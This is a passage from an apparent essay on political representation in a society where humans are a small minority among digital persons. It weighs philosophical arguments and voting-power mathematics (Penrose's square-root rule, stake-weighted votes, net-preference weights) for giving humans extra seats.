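Ingham and Kolodny doubt that belonging to a majority gives an individual more power. If one white voter turned against white supremacy and everyone else voted as before, that voter would lose. Abizadeh's view seems to require that the other white voters would have changed their minds too. Ingham and Kolodny compare the voter to a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it, so that rain usually follows his prayers even though he has no power over the weather.

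They also construct a case in which the usual loser has more power. Five people vote by simple majority. A losing vote scores 0, and a winning vote scores 3 divided by the number of people on the winning side. A winning vote therefore scores 1 in a 3-2 result and 0.6 in a 5-0 result. Suppose voter 1 wants a yes and has an 80% chance of facing four opponents. Otherwise, voters 2 and 3 also vote yes, and voters 4 and 5 vote no. With everyone else's vote held fixed, voter 1 has an expected score of 0.2 for a yes and 0.68 for a no. For voter 5, who is usually on the winning side, the scores are 0.15 and 0.6. Voter 1 scores higher with either vote, despite losing 80% of the time.

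Ingham and Kolodny suggest other grounds for the minority's complaint, such as that its members never get what they vote for, that the resulting policies oppress them, or that the majority as a group has more power than the minority as a group. Never getting one's way can't justify extra seats on its own, or lifelong libertarians and Bolsheviks would deserve them too. Copying would weaken that ground further, because a sponsor could create a persistent minority by making 10,000 copies of one mind with an eccentric opinion. Humans would have a better case if they appealed to the danger to their vital interests.

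In *Political Equality* (1989), the political philosopher Charles Beitz offers a way to weigh that danger against the burden on everyone else. He asks whether each citizen could reasonably accept the terms on which people take part in politics. Citizens may object to terms that mark them as inferior, leave their important interests unprotected, or prevent informed public debate. Humans could object that 1% of the seats left their interests unprotected, and digital persons could object that having a ninety-ninth of a human's voting weight marked them as inferior. Beitz's test therefore points towards the smallest inequality that would keep humans safe.

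### Seats, vetoes and rights

Seats protect a minority from a united majority only if the minority has enough of them to block a bill. Where a simple majority decides, a group with 40% of the seats loses as surely as one with 1%. The black voters in Ingham and Kolodny's example would need half the seats, which would give each of them twice a white voter's weight. If humans were 1% of the electorate, each would need 99 times a digital person's weight. The square-root rule would give humans 9.1% of the seats, too few to block a bill if digital persons always voted together.

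If digital members disagreed with one another, humans with the same 9.1% could settle any vote on which the digital members split more evenly than 55 to 45, and both sides would have reason to bargain for human support. But humans with that bargaining power would no longer be a persistent minority, so they would have less need of extra seats.

Even half the seats would only let humans block new laws. Suppose digital persons' demand for land and electricity doubled the price of food while the basic income stayed the same. Humans would be worse off without any bill for their members to defeat, and those members couldn't raise the basic income alone. A constitutional right to an income that covers food, housing and medical care might protect humans better, because a court could order the government to raise the payment.

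Mráz (2023) argues in *Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?* that members of a permanent minority may be due more than equal power, but only if no other institution can secure their equal status. He defines a permanent minority as a group that can't form coalitions without giving up political views that are part of its identity. The extra power may be permanent, whereas quotas that correct an injustice should end once they have done so. If enforceable rights were enough to secure humans' equal status, Mráz's view would rule out extra human seats.

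Rights might not be enough to protect humans, because legislators usually fund the courts and have a say in choosing judges and amending the constitution. Rights also protect against some dangers better than others, since a judge can more easily tell whether humans have enough to eat than whether the government spends too little on research into human diseases.

Humans would therefore need some political power to guard their rights, but perhaps much less than half the seats in a chamber. If they were 1% of the electorate, proportional representation would give them seven of 720 seats. The constitution could list a few rights of humans and require majorities of both the human members and the whole chamber to change them. Four of the seven human members could then block a change, although humans would have no more seats per head than anyone else. The list would have to be short, since a similar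 veto over taxes paralysed Cyprus.

*When Should the Majority Rule?* points out that rules restraining majorities can protect individual rights, ethnic or religious minorities, rural areas, or powerful bodies such as armies and monarchies. It argues that some of these protections are more essential to liberal democracy than others, and that some are antithetical to it. Human seats could at first protect a ruling class, while humans still owned most of the land and power stations, and only later a vulnerable minority. A right to subsistence would need no adjustment, because it would have little effect while humans were rich and would start to matter when they became poor.

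### Humanity as a people

The second justification, the equality of peoples, can apply even if humans are not in danger. The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis calls the EU a "demoicracy", from the Greek word for peoples, because its peoples govern together without becoming one people. In *The Case for Demoicracy in the European Union* (2013), Francis Cheneval and Frank Schimmelfennig develop the idea by adapting Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose fair rules without knowing what place in society they will have. In their version, the negotiators represent both individual citizens and whole peoples. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig argue that citizens and peoples should have equal rights in lawmaking, and that each people should have to consent to the basic rules and be free to leave.

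In *A Republican Europe of States* (2019), Richard Bellamy gives more weight to national democracy. He sees the EU as an association of self-governing states whose peoples should be able to deal with one another without any dominating the rest.

If a union owes equal respect to its citizens and to its peoples, it can't give every citizen equal weight and every people equal weight in a single set of seats, because its peoples differ in size. It can have two chambers, or it can compromise within one, as the Cambridge Compromise does with its base seats. This reasoning would still apply if the number of humans fell. The Maltese would still be a people if their population fell to 50,000, and humans might likewise keep their claim at a millionth of the electorate.

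Humanity is probably not a people in the required sense. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls gives a liberal people three features: a reasonably just government that serves its interests, common sympathies among its members, and a moral character, which includes a willingness to offer fair terms to other peoples. Humans living among a digital majority might come to feel common sympathies, but they would have no government of their own, since each of their many governments covers only some of them. The Maltese, by contrast, are a people partly because they make decisions together through a parliament, courts and parties.

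Humans could create institutions of their own. Norway, Sweden and Finland each have an elected parliament for the Sámi, an indigenous people who live among other citizens. A human assembly that ran hospitals, schools and food reserves would give humans a better claim to be a people. But shared institutions would then define the people, and a digital person who worked in a human hospital and wanted to live under the assembly's laws might ask to join. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether a human could opt in to a constitution for artificial persons, and whether an artificial person could opt in to one for humans. If the human people admitted such applicants, its seats would no longer belong only to humans, and if it excluded them, membership would still depend on biology.

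Equality of peoples gives humans half of a chamber of peoples only if digital persons form exactly one other people. That seems unlikely, since Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If digital persons formed 99 peoples, each with its own institutions, humans would have one vote in a hundred. Humans could hardly call this an abuse of the rules if the 99 peoples were genuine.

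Minds that could copy themselves and merge might instead form no lasting communities. They would then be citizens but not a people, so humans would hold every seat in a chamber of peoples. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's negotiators would be unlikely to accept a chamber that left nearly all citizens unrepresented but could veto laws affecting them.

Demoicracy describes countries that share a few powers, so it may not fit humans and digital persons if they live side by side under one government. But the two groups could share fewer powers than neighbours usually do. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the possibility of separate principles of justice for the two groups, with some points of constitutional contact. Humans might run their own schools and hospitals, digital persons might make their own rules on copying, and a joint chamber would handle what both depend on, such as land, electricity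 and the atmosphere. Equal seats for the two groups would be easier to defend in that chamber than in a legislature that decided everything, and the chamber would still make some of the decisions that most affect human survival.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Allocating power separately for each decision would avoid having to decide who is a people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, hold that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. A stake is how much the decision affects someone's interests, and caring strongly about an issue doesn't by itself give someone a stake. They argue that equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they usually are in a national election, but disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people who are barely affected can then overrule people who are badly affected.

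They see this principle in many existing arrangements. Towns decide local matters because residents have the most at stake, shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and individuals decide alone what to believe. The principle is also a reason not to let a majority with little at stake impose a great loss on a minority.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey support it with a theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a concave function, which makes a given gain count for more when the person is badly off. In a choice between x and y, person i's vote has the weight

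|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|.

Suppose everyone votes for whichever option serves their own interests better. Option x wins if those who gain from it have more total weight than those who lose:

Σ over gainers [f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))] > Σ over losers [f(Iᵢ(y)) − f(Iᵢ(x))].

Collecting the terms for x on one side and those for y on the other gives

Σ over everyone f(Iᵢ(x)) > Σ over everyone f(Iᵢ(y)).

The vote therefore picks the option that does more good in total, with extra weight for the worse off. If f is the square root, someone who falls from 4 to 1 has a weight of 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who falls from 100 to 81 also has a weight of 10 − 9 = 1, despite losing more than six times as much.

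Under this principle, a human's voting weight relative to a digital person's, w, equals the ratio of the human's stake to the digital person's. If humans are a fraction h of the population, they hold wh/(wh + 1 − h) of the total voting weight.

The table assumes that humans are 1% of the electorate and uses invented stakes to show how much the result would vary between decisions.

| Decision | Each human's stake | Each digital person's stake | Human share of the voting weight |
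|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on air pollution | 500 | 1 | 83.5% |
| Whether to turn farmland into solar farms | 1,000 | 10 | 50.3% |
| General taxation | 10 | 10 | 1% |
| Technical standards for computer hardware | 1 | 20 | 0.05% |
| Whether owners may delete older digital minds | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001% |

If votes were weighted by stakes, humans would dominate decisions about air, because they breathe it and digital persons don't. Humans would have about half the weight in decisions about farmland, which could be used to grow their food or to generate electricity for digital persons. In decisions about deleting digital persons, each digital person would have 1,000 times the weight of a human.

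The case in the last row is plausible. If owners replaced older minds as quickly as Shulman and Bostrom expect, very many digital minds would die young although they could have lived for a long time. This would give them a strong claim to the resources needed to keep them running.

Digital persons could have the greater stake even in a decision that put human lives at risk. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If stakes were measured in months of life, each digital mind would have twelve times the human's stake, and the ten together would have 120 times. Shulman and Bostrom also think that well-being depends on time as the mind experiences it, so for minds running a thousand times faster than a human brain, the ratio would be 120,000 to one. If votes were weighted by stakes, humans could therefore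 be outvoted on their own food supply, even if no other issue mattered more to them.

The principle also fits badly with permanent seats. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that officials would have to measure stakes separately for each pair of options. A human might have a lot at stake in a choice between moderate limits on pollution and no limits, but very little in a choice between moderate and strict limits. Any fixed share of a chamber would be too large for some decisions and too small for others. Half the seats would be about right for the farmland decision in the table, but fifty times what humans are due on general taxation.

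Separate bodies for separate subjects would match votes to stakes more closely, with humans holding most of the votes on air quality and digital persons holding most of them on hardware. Someone would then have to classify each bill. A bill that permitted more pollution to build more data centres would belong to both bodies, and legislators could combine unrelated measures to send them to whichever body was more likely to pass them.

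Measuring the stakes would be just as contentious. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that people often know roughly who has more at stake without knowing what those people want, so a vote is still necessary. They offer the principle as a general guide, not a demand for exact proportions. That may be enough for air pollution, but it helps little in comparing a human's fear of hunger with the wishes of a mind that nobody fully understands. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also want to weight votes, but they argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method faces serious objections and prefer a criterion based on personal autonomy.

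Brighouse and Fleurbaey do offer humans one safeguard. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because knowing more doesn't entitle anyone to speak for other people's interests. Digital persons who understood economics or climate science better than any human would get no extra votes for it. They could still win people over with good arguments, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider legitimate, unlike manipulation and threats.

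### Does equal status require equal votes?

All three justifications must be compatible with the idea that digital persons may matter as much as humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against the principle of substrate non-discrimination, which Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2014. Under this principle, two beings that function the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material their minds run on. A companion principle extends this to beings that differ only in how they came to exist.

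A rule that gave humans extra seats because they are made of cells would be hard to reconcile with this principle. The conflict would be clearest for a digital person whose mind was an exact copy of a human's. But many digital minds would work very differently from human ones, and the principle allows rules based on real differences. Humans age, need food and can't copy themselves. A rule based on those facts would have to include anyone else in the same position. A digital person who could not be copied and depended on one fragile machine might have a claim to some of the same protection.

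The principle allows people with equal status to have unequal votes. According to Mráz, some philosophers think political equality always requires equal power, while others think it requires only equal status. He sides mostly with the second group, since a member of parliament has more power than other citizens without being their superior. But he adds that political power is also a resource people use to pursue their own aims, and that everyone is normally due an equal share. On his account, a rule that over-represented humans would deprive digital persons of something valuable, even if the rule was justified overall.

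Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would extend equal status further than Shulman and Bostrom's principle does. They argue that an AI system could have Rawls's two capacities, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, without being sentient, that is, without being able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Rawls held that people who have these two capacities to at least a minimum degree are equals, even if some have them to a higher degree. He compared them to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however close they are to the edge.

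They reject the alternative of ranking persons by sentience because it would create a caste system. Some humans experience pleasure only faintly and would rank below other humans. If someone built a machine more sentient than any human, it would rank above all of them. An argument for human seats based on the richness of human experience could likewise end up favoring such machines.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's doubts about counting persons who can copy themselves also make it unclear what would count as equal votes. Suppose there are 100 humans and ten digital persons, each of whom makes 989 copies. If every copy is a person, there are 9,900 digital voters and humans are 1% of the electorate. If each original and its copies are one person, there are ten digital voters and humans are 91%. Humans would need a weight of 99 each to hold half the seats on the first count, but would already have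 a large majority on the second. Anyone who supports one person, one vote would have to choose between these counts, and the choice would matter more than any rule for allocating seats.

The stakes principle has the same difficulty. If an owner deletes 989 of 990 identical copies, 989 persons may have died, or one person may have lost a few hours of separate memories. Digital persons' combined weight in a vote on deletion could differ almost a thousandfold depending on which description is used.

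Rawls's thought experiment, with negotiators who don't know whether they will be human or digital, is a natural way to settle such questions fairly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that humans could take part properly, because negotiators have to understand every position they might end up in. Humans may be unable to imagine what is good for a being that can divide and merge and might have no inner life. By contrast, an artificial person trained on centuries of human writing would probably understand humans fairly well. Digital legislators might therefore know what humans need without human members to tell them, but that knowledge alone would not give them a reason to vote for it.

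## The mathematical case for giving small groups more weight per person

Some statisticians and economists defend giving small groups more weight per person while assuming that all citizens matter equally. They argue that weights in proportion to population can give people in large groups too much influence. This argument does not favour any one group, unlike those based on a promise, a danger or a special status for humans.

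Most of this work concerns two-tier voting. Citizens first vote within their groups, and then one delegate from each group casts the group's whole weight for or against a proposal, as governments do in the Council of the EU. The delegate casts the same weight whether the group split 51 to 49 or was unanimous.

### Penrose's square-root rule

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed his rule in 1946 for the General Assembly of the United Nations, according to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*. He defined a citizen's voting power as the chance that their vote changes the outcome when every other voter decides by tossing a fair coin.

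Take a group with an odd number of voters, n. One voter decides the group's position only if the other n − 1 split evenly. They can vote in 2^(n−1) equally likely ways, so the chance of an even split is

P = (n − 1)! / {[((n − 1)/2)!]² × 2^(n−1)}.

For large n, Stirling's approximation for factorials reduces this to

P ≈ √(2/(πn)).

Each member's chance of deciding the group's position is about 8% in a group of 101 people and 0.8% in a group of 10,001. When a group is a hundred times larger, that chance is only ten times smaller.

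A citizen who decides the group's position changes the final result only if the group's delegate is also decisive in the assembly. If the chance of that is B, the overall influence of a citizen in a group of n people is B × √(2/(πn)). Everyone has the same influence only if B rises in proportion to √n, so a group with four times as many people should have twice the power. If it had four times the power, each of its members would have twice the influence of someone in the smaller group.

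### Voting power and seats

Penrose's rule specifies how much power each group should have, not how many votes or seats. Power and votes can differ greatly. In an example from *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004), four delegates have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, and a majority wins. Any two of the first three can pass a proposal together, so those three have equal power. The fourth has none, because its two votes can never change the result.

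Power follows weight more closely when there are many delegates and none dominates. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* proves some special cases in which the ratio of two delegates' powers approaches the ratio of their weights as the number of delegates grows. The quota, the share of the total weight needed to pass a proposal, also matters. *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* reports that experts who favour square-root weights have usually proposed quotas of 60% to 74%. Grimmett (2018) concludes in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems* that politicians should set the quota, informed by theory.

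No quota can make Penrose's rule work with only two groups. If there are a hundred digital persons for every human, the rule would give the human delegate a tenth of the digital delegate's power. But with two delegates, either one decides everything or they have equal power, because each can block (or pass) a proposal alone. The only way to get a ratio of one to ten is a lottery in which the human delegate decides one vote in eleven, picked at random.

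A parliament does not need Penrose's square-root rule if its members vote as the people they represent would. When a group is split 51 to 49, its members split the same way, and seats proportional to population give the same result as a direct vote of the whole electorate. The two senators from an American state can vote on opposite sides, and members of the European Parliament sit by party rather than by country. Penrose's argument therefore supports using the square-root rule to give humans extra seats only if the human members and the digital members each vote as a block.

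### Weighting a group by its net preference

In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) look for the voting rule that gives citizens the greatest total benefit. If 62% of a country's people favour a proposal and 38% oppose it, the country's net preference is 24% of its population. Barberà and Jackson prove that each delegate's vote should have a weight equal to the average size of the net preference it represents, if preferences in different countries are independent and people gain as much from a good decision as they lose from a bad one. They also allow for some people caring more than others, but their main calculations count everyone equally.

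If people within a group also decide independently, Penrose's formula gives its expected net preference. A voter who breaks a tie always adds one to the winning margin. When there is no tie to break, the others have settled the result, so the voter is as likely to add to the margin as to reduce it. Each voter therefore adds P to the margin on average, and the whole group's expected margin is

n × √(2/(πn)) = √(2n/π).

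A group of 10,000 independent voters has an expected net preference of about 80 people, and a group of a million has one of about 800. If everyone in a group always agrees, its net preference equals its population, so weights are proportional to population.

Barberà and Jackson's smallest example has two countries with one person each and a third with three. The third country's people split 3-0 a quarter of the time and 2-1 otherwise, an average margin of 1.5, so its weight should be 1.5, not 3. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the third country would decide every vote, and the total expected benefit would be 1.5. Weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 let any two countries win and raise the total to 1.75.

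Most countries are neither unanimous nor made up of wholly independent voters. Barberà and Jackson therefore divide each country into equal blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, and different blocks decide independently. They consider two versions:

- **Fixed-size blocks:** every block has the same number of people, so a larger country has more blocks. Weights rise roughly with the square root of population once there are many blocks.
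- **Fixed number of blocks:** every country has the same number, so a larger country has larger blocks. Weights are exactly proportional to population.

With blocks of a million people, the first version explains 96% of the variation in the voting weights that EU governments agreed for the Council in the Nice Treaty of 2000, while population alone explains 81%. The second version matches the proportional weights in the EU's later draft constitution. Barberà and Jackson suspect that the most accurate model is between the two, since Malta has more than one block but probably fewer than Germany.

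Copying would tend to make digital blocks larger, because a copy starts with the opinions of the original. Unless copies soon developed different opinions, the second version would describe digital persons better, and humans would have no claim to extra weight per person.

Under Barberà and Jackson's rule, the human relative weight, w, has a simple form. A group's weight per head is its average winning margin as a fraction of its members, so

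w = average human margin / average digital margin.

Humans should have more weight per head than digital persons only if their votes are more lopsided. If both groups usually split 55 to 45, then w, the ratio of a human's weight to a digital person's, is 1. If humans split 75 to 25 and digital persons 55 to 45, w is 5.

The rule maximises the total benefit but does not share it equally. When two countries have one block each and a third has seven, the third has a weight of about 2.19 and outvotes the other two combined. People in the small countries then gain nothing, on average, from the union's votes. Similarly, in a chamber with one human delegate and one digital delegate, the one with the larger weight would decide everything.

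Humans could still have a veto if bad changes harmed people much more than good changes helped them. If the harm were γ times the benefit, Barberà and Jackson would require γ/(γ + 1) of the total weight to approve a change. With a hundred digital persons for every human and square-root weights, the human delegate could block changes if γ were above 10, compared with 100 under proportional weights. The 73.9% quota in the Nice Treaty corresponds to a γ of about 3.

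### Choosing from a range of options

Penrose's voters choose between yes and no, but legislators often choose a level, such as a tax rate. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2017), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, ask which weights would give everyone equal influence over such choices. In their model, each delegate shares the preference of the group's median voter, for whom as many others in the group want a higher level as want a lower one. The assembly adopts the option that no alternative can beat.

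A member of a group of n people has a 1/n chance of being its median voter, which shrinks faster with group size than the 1/√n in Penrose's model. However, the median opinion varies less in a large group, so its delegate is more often near the political centre, where the assembly's decisions tend to fall. If everyone's opinions are independent, this advantage grows in proportion to √n. Weights proportional to √n then offset the remaining disadvantage for members of large groups, so Penrose's square-root rule still holds, but for a different reason.

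It fails as soon as people in a group have a little in common. Suppose each person's preferred tax rate is the sum of a personal component, with variance σ²_G, and a component shared by the whole group, with variance σ²_H. If both components follow a normal distribution, the variance of the group's median is approximately

πσ²_G/(2n) + σ²_H.

Only the first term shrinks as the group grows. In a group of a million, the shared component matters as much as all the personal ones combined if its standard deviation is an eight-hundredth of theirs. A larger group then has little advantage in being close to the centre, so it needs weight nearly proportional to its population. Kurz and colleagues tested this on the populations of the American states and EU countries. They found that the best weights moved quickly from the square root of population towards proportionality as differences between the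 groups increased.

They call full independence a "knife-edge" assumption that needs special justification, though a constitution's designers might have moral reasons to ignore differences between groups. Politicians have been less cautious about Penrose's rule. Poland's president and prime minister invoked it during negotiations over the Lisbon Treaty, as Kurz and colleagues recall.

Their results apply to assemblies with many groups. They consider a case with only two groups, both nearly unanimous and one twenty times larger than the other, and find it "very debatable" whether equal weights would be fairer than letting the larger group decide everything. Equal weights could also cause an enormous loss of welfare. A chamber with one human unit and one digital unit would face the same problem, and the difference in size would probably be much greater.

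### Real voters do not toss coins

If voters were independent, large elections would nearly always be close. With a million voters, a candidate's share would usually be within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. Gelman and colleagues tested this on presidential results in every American state from 1960 to 2000. Under independence, the winning margin would fall in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters in the state, but the best fit was n^(−0.16). They found similarly weak declines in elections to Congress and state legislatures, and in European national elections.

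They attribute the difference to local, regional and national swings, such as those after a recession or a scandal. To check, they removed the national swing from each presidential election and assigned congressional districts to states at random. Margins in these imaginary states fell in proportion to n^(−0.494), almost exactly as in Penrose's model. His mathematics is sound, but real neighbours influence one another and react to the same events.

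Across these elections, the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly proportional to n^(−0.9). Gelman and colleagues conclude that proportional weights are "basically fair" and that square-root weights would be unfair to people in large groups.

If human and digital elections followed the same pattern, a human minority of 1% would deserve some extra weight per person, but not much. Equal influence would require a group's power to be proportional to n^0.9, where n is the group's size, so each human would have 99^0.1, or about 1.6, times a digital person's weight. Humans would have 1.6% of the total weight, compared with 9.1% under the square-root rule. Grimmett and colleagues also used an exponent of 0.9 in one of their formulas for the European Parliament, but they chose it to give Germany exactly 96 seats.

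Gelman and colleagues argue that coin tosses are not the only neutral assumption about voting. This is their answer to a defender of Penrose, who could say that a constitution should ignore how people happen to vote and that coin tosses are the natural neutral assumption. Another option is to assume that each voter in a group has the same chance of voting yes, but that nobody knows this chance in advance. This also favours neither side, but the chance of casting a decisive vote now falls in proportion to 1/n, so proportional weights are fair again.

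### Diminishing returns to getting one's way

*Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2013) argues for degressive weights without assuming that voters within each group are independent. It assumes that a citizen's benefit from a constitution depends on how often its decisions match the citizen's wishes, and that each additional match is worth less than the one before. People in large groups get their way more often, so another favorable decision benefits them less. Shifting some power to small groups can therefore increase the total benefit.

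Let π be how often a group's members get their way under the best rule, and ψ(π) the benefit each of them receives. Koriyama and colleagues prove that the group's weight should be proportional to n × ψ′(π), where n is its population and ψ′(π) is the extra benefit per member from a small increase in π. If this extra benefit does not decline as π rises, weights should be proportional to population. If only the worst-off citizens count, every group should have equal weight. Cases between these extremes give degressive weights, which rise with population but less than proportionally. The result also holds for a parliament whose members split as their voters do, so it avoids the main difficulty with applying Penrose's rule to seats.

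It would still do little for a small human minority. Suppose humans and digital persons form two internally united groups whose opinions are unrelated, and the digital group decides everything. Digital persons always get their way, and humans do half the time by chance. Giving humans a few of the decisions increases the total benefit only if

human share > 1 / [1 + ψ′(½)/ψ′(1)].

If succeeding twice as often halves the value of further success, the ratio in the brackets is 2, and humans must be more than a third of the population to qualify. A minority of 1% would qualify only if further success were worth at least 99 times as much to someone who succeeds half the time as to someone who always succeeds.

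Humans would have a better case if the two groups disagreed about everything, because they would then win only when they had the power to decide. Koriyama and colleagues assume that groups' opinions are independent, and warn that correlations between groups can overturn their theorem, but the same measure of benefit can be applied to this case. Let humans decide a fraction q of the issues, and let the value of further success fall as 1/π^a. The total benefit is greatest when

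q/(1 − q) = [h/(1 − h)]^(1/a),

where h is the human share of the population.

| If winning twice as often cuts the value of further success to | a | Decisions for a human minority of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A half | 1 | 1% |
| A quarter | 2 | 9.1% |
| A thousandth | About 10 | 38.7% |

Even if the two groups are always in conflict, moderately diminishing returns from winning decisions justify giving humans only their proportional share. The returns must diminish faster to justify square-root weights, and much faster to justify giving humans close to half the decisions.

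Each additional vote a group wins may also be worth more than the last. Koriyama and colleagues give the example of military sanctions that work only if legislators renew them several times. Protecting a basic income could be similar, since humans who won nine votes out of ten might still starve if they lost the tenth. They would need to win every vote on that subject, and winning a larger share of all votes would not guarantee that.

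### A million identical copies

Suppose 10,000 humans share an electorate with a million digital persons. The table gives the human share of the total weight under Barberà and Jackson's rule. In the last two columns, the million digital persons are copies that run one mind's software and always agree. In one of these columns, each copy counts as a separate person who gains or loses from a decision, and in the other, all the copies count as a single person.

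| Humans | A million independent digital persons | A million copies, each a separate person | A million copies, together one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.1% | 0.008% | 98.8% |
| In 100 blocks of 100 | 49.9% | 0.08% | 99.9% |
| Unanimous | 92.6% | 1.0% | 99.99% |

Humans are about 1% of all persons in the first two columns but have extra weight only in the first. If each copy is a person, the copies have a net preference of a million on every issue. Humans can match that per head only if they are unanimous too. If they form their preferences independently of one another, each human has only about a 125th of a copy's weight. The formula for w also gives humans at most the same weight per head as copies, since no human margin can exceed the copies' 100%.

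If the copies are one person, they have a weight of 1, and humans outweigh them whether or not humans agree with one another. But humans are then 99.99% of all persons and don't need extra weight. The case for extra weight therefore depends on how many persons the copies are, a moral question that can't be settled mathematically. If a law would make every copy suffer, and each copy's suffering matters separately, then by Barberà and Jackson's reasoning that suffering counts a million times.

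The large human shares in the first column depend on digital persons being almost evenly split. Unanimous humans outweigh a million independent digital persons because the expected digital margin is only about 800. If digital persons instead split 505,000 to 495,000 on average, their net preference of 10,000 would cancel that of the humans, and any wider margin would put humans in the minority by weight. Unanimous humans also wouldn't need extra weight to settle a close digital vote, because their 10,000 ballots would do so under one person, one vote.

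Penrose's aim of equal influence gives no clearer answer. Grimmett distinguishes two kinds of influence, which are equal for independent voters but not for copies. Absolute influence is the chance that changing one vote alone would change the result. Conditional influence is the chance of a yes result if a given person voted yes, minus the chance if that person voted no. Changing one copy's vote never changes the group's position, so its absolute influence is zero however much weight the group has. But the copies all vote the same way, so each has a conditional influence of 1 within the group. Someone in a group of 10,000 independent humans has a conditional influence of 0.008 within theirs. To give each human the same conditional influence as each copy, the human group would need about 125 times the power of the copies' group.

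In Ingham and Kolodny's example, a man who prays for rain when the forecast predicts it has conditional influence over the weather but no absolute influence. A copy's position differs slightly, because the reasoning that leads it to vote yes also operates in all the other copies. Whether this gives each copy power over the result, or gives power only to the mind they share, again depends on how many persons the copies count as.

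A digital population would probably include many minds, each with many copies. With 1,000 independent minds and 1,000 copies of each, the digital weight would be about 25,200 if each copy counted as one person and 25 if each mind did. The 10,000 independent humans would have 0.3% of the total weight in the first case and 76% in the second. Both are less than their proportional shares of 1% and 91%, respectively.

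The method of counting also determines what a faction could gain by making more copies. If every copy counts as a person, then under Barberà and Jackson's rule, doubling the number of copies of each mind doubles the digital group's weight, while doubling the number of independent minds, with the same number of copies of each, multiplies it by only about 1.41. A faction would therefore gain more by mass-producing loyal supporters than by creating the same number of people with opinions of their own.
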